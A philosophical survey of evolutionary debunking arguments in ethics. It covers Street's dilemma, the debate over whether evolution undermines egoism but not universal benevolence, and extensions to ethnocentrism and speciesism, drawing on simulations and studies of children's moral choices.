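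On Street's account, people inherit basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, like the pull a bird may feel to feed its chicks. She does not claim that they inherit moral beliefs themselves. People can notice such a tendency and decide to resist it, but if the tendencies had been very different, people's considered judgements would probably have been different too. Street imagines humans who had evolved more like social insects, caring intensely about the whole community and seeing their own survival as good only if it was useful to the rest. Philosophers in such a community might have found egoism so strange that they saw no need to refute it.

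Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on their being roughly right. If they are, a realist has to say how natural selection relates to the independent truths about value, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

Suppose the realist says that natural selection has pushed people's values in directions unrelated to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would reach Bermuda only by luck. If people's values have drifted in the same way, most of their judgements about value are probably wrong.

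An obvious objection is that people can reason about their values and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but she denies that it gives them an independent check, because they can assess one value judgement only by relying on others. If all the judgements they started with are unreliable, so are the ones they use to assess the rest.

If Street is right about this, realists could still use reasoning to expose inconsistencies and to correct misjudgements of what other people think or need, since those are ordinary matters of fact. But they would have no standard free of evolution's distorting influence for deciding how much other people's needs should count.

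The realist could instead say that there is a relation, because natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account. Her rival adaptive link account is that value judgements helped people reproduce by connecting circumstances with useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. On the tracking account, parents who judged that they should care for their children did well because they had grasped a truth, whereas on the adaptive link account they did well because they cared for their children and so left more offspring.

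Street argues that the second explanation is better science. It does not require independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is obvious why noticing a fire or a predator helps people survive, but not why noticing an independent truth about value would, since such a truth cannot physically harm anyone. And it explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse, which the tracking account cannot explain by saying that the judgement behind them is true.

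### Street's example of pain

Pain looks like a counterexample to this argument. It seems to be bad whatever anyone thinks about it, and natural selection gave animals the ability to feel it. Street considers only the claim that a person's pain gives that person a reason to stop it. She thinks if realism fails for that claim, it also fails for the claim that one person's pain gives other people a reason to help.

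Street asks the realist whether a sensation has to bother someone to count as pain. Suppose the realist says it does not. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Street imagines a further drug that makes a man enjoy the sensation from his broken leg. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk. But it seems implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it while he is enjoying it.

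If the realist still insists that it does, Street returns to her original dilemma. Creatures that enjoyed the feeling of their bones breaking would have left far fewer descendants than creatures that hated it. Natural selection would therefore have led people to regard such sensations as bad whether or not they really were.

The realist might instead say that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is averse to it. In Street's view, the badness of pain would then depend on that aversion, which is an evaluative attitude.

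A realist can accept this last point and adopt a weaker position. Perhaps a sensation is bad for a creature only because the creature hates it, but is still bad regardless of what anyone believes or judges. This seems a reasonable way to maintain that pain is bad, and it requires no concession from a realist who never meant to claim more. But it does not by itself explain how people could know that hated sensations are bad, so the question about justification remains.

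Street's own response to the dilemma is to give up realism. On the kind of view she uses as an illustration, people have a reason to do something if the judgement that they have that reason would survive scrutiny in light of all their other values. People can still make mistakes about value on this view, but a father whose preference for his own children survives that scrutiny has a reason to favour them. Street's argument therefore gives no special support to impartiality. To get that support, de Lazari-Radek and Singer had to show that evolution undermines some moral beliefs but not others.

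### How the argument is supposed to favour impartiality

In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of Street's case but argue, in five steps, that it does not apply to one principle.

1. An intuition deserves the most trust if it meets three conditions. Careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident, other careful thinkers independently agree, and there is no plausible explanation of it as the outcome of evolution or some other process that does not track the truth.
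2. Evolution plausibly explains the belief that people should put their own good, and that of their kin, first. Ancestors who held this belief would have tended to leave more descendants, so it fails the third condition.
3. Evolution does not explain belief in universal benevolence in the same way. Ancestors who acted on that principle would have spent time and resources on strangers at the expense of themselves and their children.
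4. A general capacity for reason explains belief in universal benevolence better. People acquired this capacity because it solved practical problems, but once they had it they could also recognise truths that did nothing for their survival.
5. Universal benevolence therefore keeps its justification and egoism loses its own. Sidgwick's dualism is resolved in favour of impartiality.

The fourth step relies on a comparison with mathematics. Some people can do advanced mathematics, though nobody thinks that natural selection favoured people for this ability. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that natural selection could not easily have produced minds that reason well about food and danger but cannot reason about numbers or morality.

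Street had already considered the idea that people grasp truths about value through a by-product of some other ability. She thinks such a specialised ability would be extraordinarily unlikely to arise by accident, just as the human eye would be. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that they are not proposing a specialised moral ability. According to Crisp, they hold that if universal benevolence is true independently of experience, rational beings should tend to converge on it, other things being equal, as they do on other such truths.

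They also draw on Sidgwick's response to Darwin, who had suggested that if people lived like bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick thought this might cast doubt on particular rules of common-sense morality but not on a principle as abstract as universal benevolence. People who lived like bees might still work out that one individual's good matters no more than another's.

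The comparison with mathematics shows how people could have come to know a moral truth without any evolutionary benefit from knowing it, but not that they do know one. The blog post *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) makes this objection. If universal benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, we can explain its origin without assuming that it is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need the further premise that this reasoning tracks the truth, which someone who doubts moral realism will not grant.

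The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* takes seriously the possibility that moral judgement is a by-product of general intelligence, and that people reach some moral conclusions as independently of evolution as they reach conclusions in physics. But an egoist can also say that he reached his principle by abstract reasoning.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite leading figures in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism to show that careful thinkers agree on an impersonal principle that counts everyone equally. Crisp replies that most of what these traditions teach about helping others depends on social roles or reciprocity and is very far from such a principle. An egoist could also find agreement in the same traditions that some self-love is reasonable.

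Kahane points out a gap between the first two steps. An intuition that fails one of the conditions for the greatest trust may still deserve some trust. To defeat egoism, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need the stronger claim that an evolutionary explanation makes an intuition unreliable, which Kahane notes they assume.

He also distrusts confident claims about what evolution can and cannot explain. Writers tend to find evolutionary explanations for the moral views they already oppose. He thinks comforting "just not so stories", which declare that evolution could never have produced a favoured belief, deserve as much suspicion as the more familiar just-so stories. This is a fair warning about the third step, since failing to think of an evolutionary explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

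### Whether the argument also debunks the badness of suffering

In his main objection, Kahane grants all the evolutionary claims. Suppose a doctor has one dose of morphine and two patients in equal pain. Universal benevolence implies that one patient's good matters as much as the other's, but not that relief from pain is part of anyone's good. To act on the principle, she needs some belief about what makes a life go better or worse, and the obvious candidate is that suffering is bad.

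Kahane argues that if an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit the belief that people may favour themselves, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Few beliefs have a simpler evolutionary explanation than this one, and Street's point about creatures that enjoy breaking their bones applies fully to it. If both beliefs were discredited, the impartialist would know that everyone's good counts equally without knowing what anyone's good consists of.

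Some views of a good life might survive the evolutionary argument, since evolution seems unlikely to have produced them. Kahane mentions the ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. Someone could give equal weight to everyone's opportunities for such a life, but this is not the utilitarianism that Sidgwick or Singer had in mind.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer saw the problem in their 2012 paper. They replied that if evolution explained every theory of well-being, none would have an advantage over the others on that score, and one might still be true. Kahane answers with the example of cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they admire him only because they were brainwashed. They should stop believing that he is great rather than resume arguing about why, even though he might, by chance, be great.

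The impartialist also cannot easily treat well-being as a separate topic. The belief that one should put oneself first would have been useless to an ancestor who had no idea what was good for him. Kahane argues that if natural selection favoured that belief, it must have favoured it together with beliefs about pain, pleasure and death.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, a view Parfit appears to have held. But many people say the same about their belief that they may favour their own children. A realist could also offer a third-factor explanation. If pain is bad, then natural selection led creatures to a true belief about pain by making them averse to it, even though the truth of the belief played no part in the process. This explanation assumes that pain is bad, and a realist who makes that assumption can hardly object when a partialist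 assumes that parents should put their own children first.

Giving up realism would protect the belief that pain is bad, because Street's dilemma threatens only realists. But it would protect partiality for the same reason, and strict impartiality is hard to defend if moral truths depend on people's own attitudes. Kahane thinks many people would rather give up both realism and universal benevolence than the belief that pain is bad. He suspects this might be true even of de Lazari-Radek and Singer.

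### Two attempts to save the badness of pain

De Lazari-Radek and Singer developed their position in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes as an attempt to be more Sidgwickian than Sidgwick. They defend the judgement that pain is bad by separating it from the motive to avoid pain. The pain of a burnt hand already gives a child a powerful motive to pull away. Believing that this pain is intrinsically bad would add little to the child's chances of survival, so natural selection need not have favoured the belief.

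*Out Of Their Depth?* (2023) argues that this defence fails, because a belief can have a suspect origin even if natural selection never favoured it directly. People may have confused the unpleasantness of pain with its being bad in the moral philosopher's sense. The paper also argues that separating dislike of pain from the belief that pain is bad creates a problem for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. If disliking pain does not imply that pain is bad, they can no longer move directly from how pain feels to the conclusion that it is bad. If it does imply this, the belief has the same evolutionary origin as the dislike.

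An egoist can also use this defence. Hunger and fear already make animals look after themselves, and love makes parents look after their children. A belief that one's own good has a special claim would add little to these motives, so on this reasoning natural selection did not need to favour it either. If the distinction between motive and judgement protects the belief that pain is bad from the evolutionary argument, it seems to protect self-favouring beliefs too.

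Bramble (2017) offers another defence in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. He agrees that believing that pain is bad adds little to the fitness of a creature that already hates pain, and might even reduce it by making the creature focus too much on immediate relief. The debunker therefore has to explain the hatred itself. The usual explanation, which assumes that injuries hurt, is that animals that hated the feeling were better at avoiding injury.

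Bramble proposes the reverse order. Perhaps early creatures already hated pain, but injuries did not yet cause it. Then a mutation made some creatures feel pain when injured. Because they hated pain, they avoided whatever caused it and left more descendants. On this account, natural selection explains why injuries hurt but not why animals hate pain. A realist can then say that animals hate pain because it is bad for them, and that its badness is so obvious that even simple animals can in some way detect it.

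Bramble admits a third possibility, that the hatred of pain and pain's connection with injury evolved together. A single hated feeling, set off by many different dangers, might have protected animals more efficiently than a separate aversion to each danger. The debunking explanation would then succeed. Bramble finds this implausible, because if the only purpose of pain were to be hated, any feeling could have served it. Yet pain seems to deserve the hatred, rather than being an arbitrary feeling that people happen to hate.

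This last step relies on the kind of appearance that debunkers distrust. Natural selection could have made animals hate pain and also made pain seem to deserve hatred. Kahane similarly distinguishes knowing by introspection what pain is like from knowing that it is bad. The second would be a remarkable ability, and it is unclear what it would amount to if badness is objective. Bramble also offers no biological evidence that animals hated pain before it became connected with injury. He describes a history that would help the realist and shows that debunkers often assume a different one without argument.

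Even if he is right, he has defended only the claim that pain is bad for the creature that feels it, which an egoist can accept about his own pain. The impartialist still has to show that everyone's pain counts equally.

### What natural selection would actually favour

De Lazari-Radek and Singer may also have targeted the wrong belief. Kahane observes that the belief that one has reason to promote one's own good follows from universal benevolence, since everyone's good includes one's own. To conflict with benevolence, a belief must give one's own good priority. Rational egoism goes further and holds that no one else's good matters for its own sake.

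Kahane and Crisp both doubt that evolution would have produced egoism in this strict form. The biologist William Hamilton's theory of kin selection explains why. In its simplest version, natural selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. The relatedness of parent and child is one half. If the parent loses 10 by helping and the child gains 30, the weighted benefit is 15 and selection favours helping, but a strict egoist would refuse unless he expected something in return.

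| Pattern of concern | Weight on own good | Weight on own child's good | Weight on a stranger's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational egoism | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple kin selection | 1 | 0.5 | close to 0 |
| Universal benevolence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row is only a rough guide to morality, since biologists count surviving offspring rather than well-being, and the theory predicts behaviour rather than beliefs. Strangers who are likely to return a favour would also deserve more help than the table suggests. Still, evolution favours a pattern that is neither egoism nor benevolence. Kahane adds that egoists would have done badly in the small, close communities of early humans, so evolution may better explain why most people reject egoism than why a few accept it.

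If a principle is safe from debunking because natural selection would not have favoured it, egoism looks as safe as benevolence. Crisp considers the reply that some bias towards oneself still helped survival. He answers that mathematical ability was useful too, and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 because of that.

Getting sums right was plausibly useful because the answers were true, as when a hunter had to know whether all twelve companions had returned. Putting oneself first would have been useful whether or not one's own good really had a special claim, so the comparison with arithmetic does not settle the matter in the egoist's favour. But the egoist needs to show only that he is no worse off than the defender of benevolence, who cannot say that early humans survived because they saw that everyone's good matters equally.

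De Lazari-Radek and Singer could instead direct their argument at the common belief that one may give priority to oneself and one's kin, and add that egoism gets its appeal from this belief. A philosopher who feels strongly that his own good comes first may have kept that feeling but reasoned himself out of the concern for his children that normally goes with it. This plausibly explains how some people come to find egoism attractive, though it is a guess about their psychology.

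The redirected argument would also be more interesting, because it would threaten common-sense partiality, which has far more defenders than egoism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that a greater obligation to one's own children needs some justification beyond the strong feeling that it is right. Crisp agrees, but replies that universal benevolence does too. If its defenders may appeal to self-evidence, parents may also do so to defend a greater obligation to their own children.

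### Whether benevolence can be debunked too

The objections so far mostly defend partial beliefs by comparing them with benevolence. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues instead that benevolence has a suspect origin too. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people usually make moral judgements through quick emotional reactions and find arguments for them afterwards. Andes notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Haidt's work without considering what his general theory implies for benevolence.

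Sympathy for children and allies who suffer would have been useful to early humans. A philosopher might extend this feeling to all sentient beings and mistake the result for a discovery of pure reason. The defender of benevolence can reply that sympathy alone is very partial. People feel much more for one child in front of them than for a thousand far away, so something else, perhaps the demand for consistency, has to explain why anyone would conclude that distance makes no difference. Emotion may well explain why people care about others at all, but it explains the demand for equal concern less well.

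The second argument, which Andes considers more important, is that debunking is irrelevant on the view of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept. They follow Sidgwick in holding that some moral principles are self-evident to reason, and that explaining what caused a belief in such a principle does not show the belief to be irrational. If that protects benevolence from debunking, it also protects egoism, which Sidgwick found self-evident too. Andes concludes that either both principles are debunked or neither is, and that Sidgwick's dualism remains.

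De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that some causal histories undermine a belief more than others. Someone who believes a theorem because he followed the proof is better justified than someone who believes it because a hypnotist told him to, although both beliefs have causes. But they need an independent way to tell that benevolence came from insight and egoism from instinct. A thoughtful egoist reports the same experience of careful reflection that they do. If the only evidence that he is mistaken is that egoism conflicts with benevolence, the evolutionary argument adds nothing to the original dispute.

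### Crisp's reassessment

Crisp defended a version of the dualism in *Reasons and the Good* (2006) and criticised de Lazari-Radek and Singer's paper when it appeared. As of 2025, he still thinks their evolutionary argument applies as much, or as little, to benevolence as to egoism. But he now finds egoism less secure, for reasons that have little to do with evolution.

Crisp compares what the two principles ask people to accept when everything else is equal. If two options involve the same injustice and the only relevant difference is that one produces more happiness, he thinks no reasonable person can deny that there is a reason to choose it, because choosing the other would waste something valuable for nothing.

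Now suppose the two outcomes differ only in who benefits. In the first, Crisp gets 10 and an innocent stranger gets 4, and in the second the figures are reversed. An egoist has to say that Crisp has a reason to choose the first. Crisp is more inclined here to suspect that evolution produced the intuition, because the case for the first outcome depends entirely on which of the two people he is.

Crisp imagines travellers who visit two planets. On one, rational beings sacrifice value for no reason. On the other, they are entirely unselfish and give up their own good for others without caring who is who. Crisp finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group. He also thinks that egoism depends on a common-sense view of personal identity that may not survive scrutiny.

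Crisp's first case supports less than full impartiality. A person who gives strangers' happiness only a tenth of the weight she gives her own can agree that she has a reason to make them happier when doing so requires no sacrifice. Crisp says that other reasons, including partiality to friends and relatives, could outweigh the principle he finds undeniable. His reassessment therefore counts much more against strict egoism than against parents' favouring their own children.

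Crisp's doubts about lasting selves had already led him to talk less about actions and reasons and more about better or worse events. He now also thinks the idea of free will is incoherent, which fits this change. Instead of saying that someone has a reason to free a prisoner, he would say that it would be better if the prisoner were no longer suffering.

Crisp leans towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer, but then recommends suspending judgement on the whole dispute because equally able and well-informed philosophers have long disagreed about these principles. Someone who knows this, and has no good reason to think they are a better judge than the others, should not believe that their own view is the true one. Crisp accepts that people cannot stop their own view from seeming true to them, but thinks they can stop treating that as decisive.

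He suggests that philosophers stop debating which moral theory is right for now and study what morality is, where it comes from, how people could know moral truths, and why they disagree. This advice also weakens de Lazari-Radek and Singer's case by their own standards, since one of their conditions for trusting an intuition was that other careful thinkers agree. But suspending judgement about how much strangers matter does not settle whether to give to them. People still have to choose, and may well go on choosing as before.

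### What a successful argument would establish

Suppose all these objections have answers. Consider a woman who gives a stranger's good 0.2 times the weight of her own, partly because it seems obvious to her that her own good matters more. She learns that this would have seemed obvious whether or not it was true, and accepts that she should disregard the impression. She has lost her justification for 0.2 but does not yet have one for any other weight. To justify a weight of 1, which would count the stranger's good equally with her own, she also needs positive support for universal benevolence. That support has to come from the claim that reason can recognise universal benevolence as true.

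The argument also gives someone reason to distrust the intuition only if she is a moral realist. The 2015 blog post suggests another way to resist the argument. Someone may agree that her concern for her own good reflects no objective truth, yet still want to survive and prosper, and see nothing irrational in acting on that desire.

If she accepts every step, she has good grounds to discount her self-favouring intuitions when she judges what she ought to do. She may still feel them as strongly as before. People who learn that their taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce do not usually lose the taste, though some eat less sugar. She might conclude that a stranger's good matters as much as her own and still spend her money as she always has. The evolutionary argument does not establish whether people with these grounds actually give others more weight, which is a psychological question.

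## The evolutionary argument against favouring one's group or species

Few people defend strict egoism, but many believe that their compatriots matter more than foreigners and that humans matter more than other animals. Evolution may help explain these beliefs too, so a debunking argument might also work against them.

### Debunking some moral beliefs and sparing others

Street's dilemma threatens every belief about value that a realist holds, which makes it a global debunking argument. A local debunking argument is meant to undermine only some moral beliefs. Opponents of group favouritism need a local one, because a global argument would also remove the justification for believing that foreigners and animals matter at all.

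Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, explains that such an argument needs a rule connecting the cause of a belief with its justification. A rule that people lose their justification for a belief if they would have held it even if it were false would be too strict. Suppose a jury has eyewitnesses, fingerprints and DNA evidence against a defendant. The jurors would also believe him guilty if a vast conspiracy had framed him, so this rule would forbid them to trust any evidence, however strong.

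Cosker-Rowland's replacement adds a condition, so that people lose their justification for a belief if they have good reason to think that some process caused it, and should also think that the process would have caused it even if the belief were false. The jurors have no good reason to suspect a conspiracy. In a contrasting example, Blake watches a short video, reads some data on virtual reality therapy, and finds the data convincing. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them read the data favourably, but they won't tell her which half she was in. She should stop relying on her impression. If the chance that she had seen the cues had been one in a thousand, she could reasonably have kept relying on it.

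A local debunker therefore makes two factual claims: that there is good reason to think an untrustworthy process produced the beliefs under attack, and that there is no comparable reason to think so about the beliefs the debunker wants to keep. The philosopher Regina Rini objects that debunkers must also show that their own judgement about the process came from a trustworthy source, then show the same about that judgement, and so on without end. Cosker-Rowland replies that debunkers only need to have no good reason to be suspicious of their judgements.

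The debunker also needs a reason to distrust the process that produced the belief, and that reason can't assume the belief is false. If someone who opposes vaccines distrusts medical schools only because they teach people to trust vaccines, he can't give a doctor reason to doubt vaccines by pointing out that she learned to trust them at medical school. Similarly, nobody can debunk favouritism towards humans by calling its cause a prejudice if their only reason for calling it one is that it leads people to favour humans.

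### A simulation of group favouritism

The debunker's factual claim about ethnocentric bias is that natural selection would have favoured helping one's own group and not others. In 2006 the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a computer simulation showing that selection could do this.

Their simulated world is a grid of 50 by 50 sites, each with room for one agent. Every agent inherits one of four coloured tags, which marks its group. It also inherits one rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for whether to help neighbours of other colours, so there are four possible strategies.

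| Strategy | Neighbour of the same colour | Neighbour of another colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | helps | does not help |
| Humanitarian | helps | helps |
| Selfish | does not help | does not help |
| Traitorous | does not help | helps |

Each round has four stages.

1. A newcomer with random traits arrives at a random empty site.
2. Every agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and deals with up to four neighbours. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
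3. Agents try to reproduce, in random order. A successful agent places a copy of itself on an empty site next to it, with a small chance of a mutation in each trait.
4. Every agent has a 10% chance of dying.

After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of the agents were ethnocentric, compared with the one quarter that chance alone would produce. Ethnocentrism became this common even though the agents had no memory, no reputations and no way to recognise relatives.

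The reason is that offspring start life next to their parents, so neighbours of the same colour are often relatives with the same strategy, and help given to them tends to benefit copies of the helper. Suppose a group of ethnocentric agents meets a humanitarian group, and each agent on the border has two neighbours from each side. The humanitarian gives help four times and receives it twice, so its chance of reproducing is 12 − 4 + 6 = 14%. The ethnocentric agent gives help twice and receives it four times, so its chance is 12 − 2 + 12 = 22%. Over many rounds, the ethnocentric agent's descendants will usually take over the empty sites along the border.

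*Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, by Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, suggests on the basis of the simulation that ethnocentrism may have arisen through biological evolution, although people often suppose that it requires complex social thinking and learning. This conclusion is reasonable as long as it stays tentative. A model of this kind can show that certain simple conditions are enough to produce favouritism, but not that early humans lived under those conditions. Real groups trade, intermarry and change their membership, unlike the simulated ones. The copying of traits in the model could also represent either genetic inheritance or children learning their parents' customs, so the result does not tell us whether human ethnocentrism is biological or cultural. And since the simulated agents have no beliefs, a debunker still has to explain how a habit of helping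 one's own group leads people to believe that outsiders matter less.

*The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) removes much of the support for defending ethnocentrism as necessary for cooperation. The agents in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation did cooperate within their groups, but when Bausch removed groups from the model, the agents evolved to cooperate more. He also found that the simulation's results are sensitive to its assumptions about geography.

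### From tribe to species

In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, the philosopher François Jaquet extends the argument to animals. He challenges the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals, arguing that people hold it largely because of tribalism, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group.

Experiments with people provide better evidence for tribalism than the simulation does. In a 1973 study that Jaquet describes, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel openly assigned participants to two groups at random and asked them to allocate money to the others. Participants would accept less for their own group to stop the other group from getting more. If that reflects how much they valued outsiders' gains, they gave those gains negative weight. Jaquet adds that people favour their own groups all over the world, that even infants do so, and that humans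 lived in tribes for at least 50,000 years. Researchers still disagree about whether tribalism is an adaptation or a by-product of something else, but Jaquet's argument requires only that it evolved somehow.

He then argues that people's treatment of animals follows the tribal pattern, in which people notice a boundary between groups, sort individuals into insiders and outsiders, and then treat them differently. Young children in many cultures believe that humans are not animals. Sorting is easy because nobody meets a creature that might or might not be human. Adults deny that animals have sophisticated emotions, and feel more empathy for abused animals that are more closely related to humans. In one experiment, British participants matching names with words paired animal words with French names more often than with English names.

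*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people give humans greater protection even when the animal has higher cognitive capacities, and even when the human cannot suffer. Species membership therefore seems to matter in itself, not only because humans tend to have more capable minds. It is less clear whether tribalism is the reason. The name-matching result, for example, would also make sense if people looked down on animals for some other reason and then extended the insult to foreigners.

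Jaquet gives two reasons for distrusting tribalism as a source of moral beliefs. The first is that natural selection would have favoured tribalism whether or not insiders matter more. The second is that tribalism has a bad record, because it helps produce racism. Jaquet cites a study in which applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. The second reason meets the requirement that the vaccine example illustrates. Most defenders of human priority also think racism is wrong, so they can recognise tribalism's bad record without first changing their minds about animals.

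One might object that tribalism also produces true moral beliefs, such as the belief that we owe more to friends and family than to strangers. Jaquet answers that care for kin and the exchange of favours explain these beliefs better, and that the beliefs may be unjustified anyway. This answer does little to defend special duties towards compatriots, since a nation is the sort of large group of strangers in which tribalism is supposed to encourage cooperation.

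If the argument works, belief in human priority is unjustified, though it might still be true. Jaquet thinks this is enough to reject the belief, at least provisionally, because other intuitions remain. It seems wrong to treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as people now treat animals, and merely biological differences such as skin colour seem morally irrelevant. Once the intuition favouring humans is set aside, these suggest that species is irrelevant too. But the aliens seem important partly because they are intelligent. Someone could accept both intuitions and still give more weight to creatures with more sophisticated minds, which would favour most humans over most animals.

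### Children and the sinking boats

If belief in human superiority comes from an early tribal instinct, we might expect to find it in children. Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom (2021) tested this in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. They asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults to imagine two sinking boats whose passengers could not swim. Participants could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide. In some cases, one boat held a single person and the other held one, two, ten or a hundred dogs or pigs. In others, one boat held a single animal and the other held two, ten or a hundred people.

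The researchers combined each participant's answers into scores that ran from about −15, for always saving the animals, to about 15, for always saving the humans. A score of 0 meant treating the two equally.

| Measure | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Saved one human over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| Saved one dog over one human | 28% | 8% |
| Saved one human over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| Saved one pig over one human | 18% | 3% |
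| Average score, humans against dogs | 0.24 | 9.89 |
| Average score, humans against pigs | 4.58 | 12.3 |

When one boat held one human and the other held a hundred dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the human. The claim in the paper's abstract that "almost all" adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs overstates the figure for dogs. Children favoured humans over pigs, but less than adults did.

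The children might have been reporting whom they liked rather than what they thought was right, so in a second study Wilks and Caviola asked 61 children and 64 adults what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The gap between children and adults was about as large. It also appeared when each boat had one passenger, so the children were not just picking the larger group.

Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel. So the gap between children and adults seems to come from how much weight they give animals, not from misjudging animals' minds.

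The boat choices are an imperfect measure of moral weight, though, because a human usually has longer to live than a dog. Suppose the human would live another 50 years, each dog would live another 5, and every year of life counts equally. An impartial rescuer would save one human over nine dogs but not over eleven. So choosing the human over one or two dogs needn't reflect bias, but choosing the human over a hundred dogs is much harder to reconcile with impartiality.

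Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, separated species from intelligence with a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys much cleverer than others. They told participants that all the people and monkeys could feel pain and emotion equally, and asked whether to save a human or a monkey. They scored saving the human as −1, being unable to decide as 0 and saving the monkey as 1. When the human and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and children −0.14. In Spain, adults averaged −0.60 and children −0.18. When the Spanish study set one human against five monkeys, the difference between children and adults was not statistically significant. According to *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, other researchers have replicated the gap between children and adults in Poland.

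### Culture, evolution and what the debunker needs

Wilks and Caviola suggest that adults' strong preference for humans is partly an ideology learned from the people around them, perhaps in adolescence. They allow that a weaker preference may be present from early on. Children's scores did not rise between the ages of five and nine, so the strong preference probably develops later.

A trait that appears late can still have evolved, as puberty shows. A young child's fondness for animals may also be cultural. Wilks and Caviola point out that children in the cities of rich countries mostly encounter animals as friendly, humanlike characters, and often know nothing about how people produce meat. All these studies come from Western countries, so they don't show whether children who grow up around hunting or slaughter are equally impartial. In another study, *The developmental origins of moral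 concern*, participants became more likely with age to give every kind of being at least some moral consideration, which complicates the idea that children start out generous and learn to exclude.

The results are still hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Jaquet's causal claim. He holds that children already draw a sharp line between humans and animals, and that merely seeing two groups makes people discriminate. Yet many children in the boat studies saw the two groups and hardly discriminated between humans and dogs. One possible answer is that children draw the important boundary somewhere else, for example around the household. In the first study, children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.26 for humans against dogs, while other children averaged 2.40. The difference was not statistically significant in the smaller second study. Perhaps people inherit a readiness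 to favour insiders and learn from their culture who the insiders are. This seems plausible, but it means that evolution explains the belief in human superiority only in combination with a good deal of cultural learning.

A debunking argument need not appeal to evolution. Cosker-Rowland's rule applies to any process that would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, including the hidden cues in Blake's video. Jaquet's point about the bad record of tribalism doesn't depend on how people became tribal either.

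He has also proposed cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, as a cause. Most people who eat meat don't want to harm animals unnecessarily, and they can reduce the conflict by deciding that animals matter little. They would feel this pressure whether or not animals matter, so it is an unreliable basis for the belief that they matter little. Cognitive dissonance also fits the evidence about age better than tribalism does, because a child who doesn't know where meat comes from has no such conflict to reduce.

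But a belief is not suspect just because people learned it from their culture. People learn arithmetic from others, and many learned from others that slavery is wrong. Anyone who wants to debunk adults' preference for humans by appealing to culture has to identify a particular influence, such as the convenience of eating meat, and show that it would have encouraged the preference even if the preference were mistaken.

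### The humanist reply

Philosophers who defend human priority can answer that their position was never based on a tribal intuition. Figdor rejects their view, which she calls humanism, in *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*. Humanists hold that all humans have equal moral worth and that no other animal has as much. They usually justify this by citing cognitive capacities that only humans have, or that humans have to the highest degree, such as language with a complex grammar.

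Cosker-Rowland gives an account of debunking that helps the humanist, on which debunking undermines particular ways of reaching a belief, not the belief itself. Suppose Alice was never in the experiment with the hidden cues and came to believe in virtual reality therapy by reading the research. Blake's discovery would then give her no reason to doubt that belief. A humanist who concluded that humans have higher standing by reasoning from the value of language and planning can claim to be in the same position.

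Humanists want to include every human being, but some people have such severe cognitive disabilities that many animals can reason better than they can. If reasoning determines moral standing, it seems that these animals should rank higher, which humanists deny. Some reply that moral standing depends on belonging to a kind whose typical members are persons, and others that it depends on having the genetic basis for moral agency. Jaquet observes that neither principle is especially intuitive, and takes both as attempts to make sense of a belief that people already held because it seemed obvious. If he is right, the argument still relies on the suspect intuition. The American judge Richard Posner openly relied on it, calling his preference for humans "a moral intuition deeper than any reason that could be given for it".

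Figdor adds that appeals to special human capacities are circular. Eagles see better than people and dogs smell better, yet nobody concludes that their lives are worth more. Concluding that human lives are worth more because humans have language assumes that the capacities in which humans excel are the ones that matter morally. A humanist could answer that planning matters regardless of who excels at it, because a creature with plans for the future loses more by dying. This is a good reason to save a person before a mouse in most cases, because the person has more at stake, but it doesn't justify giving human interests extra weight when the stakes are equal.

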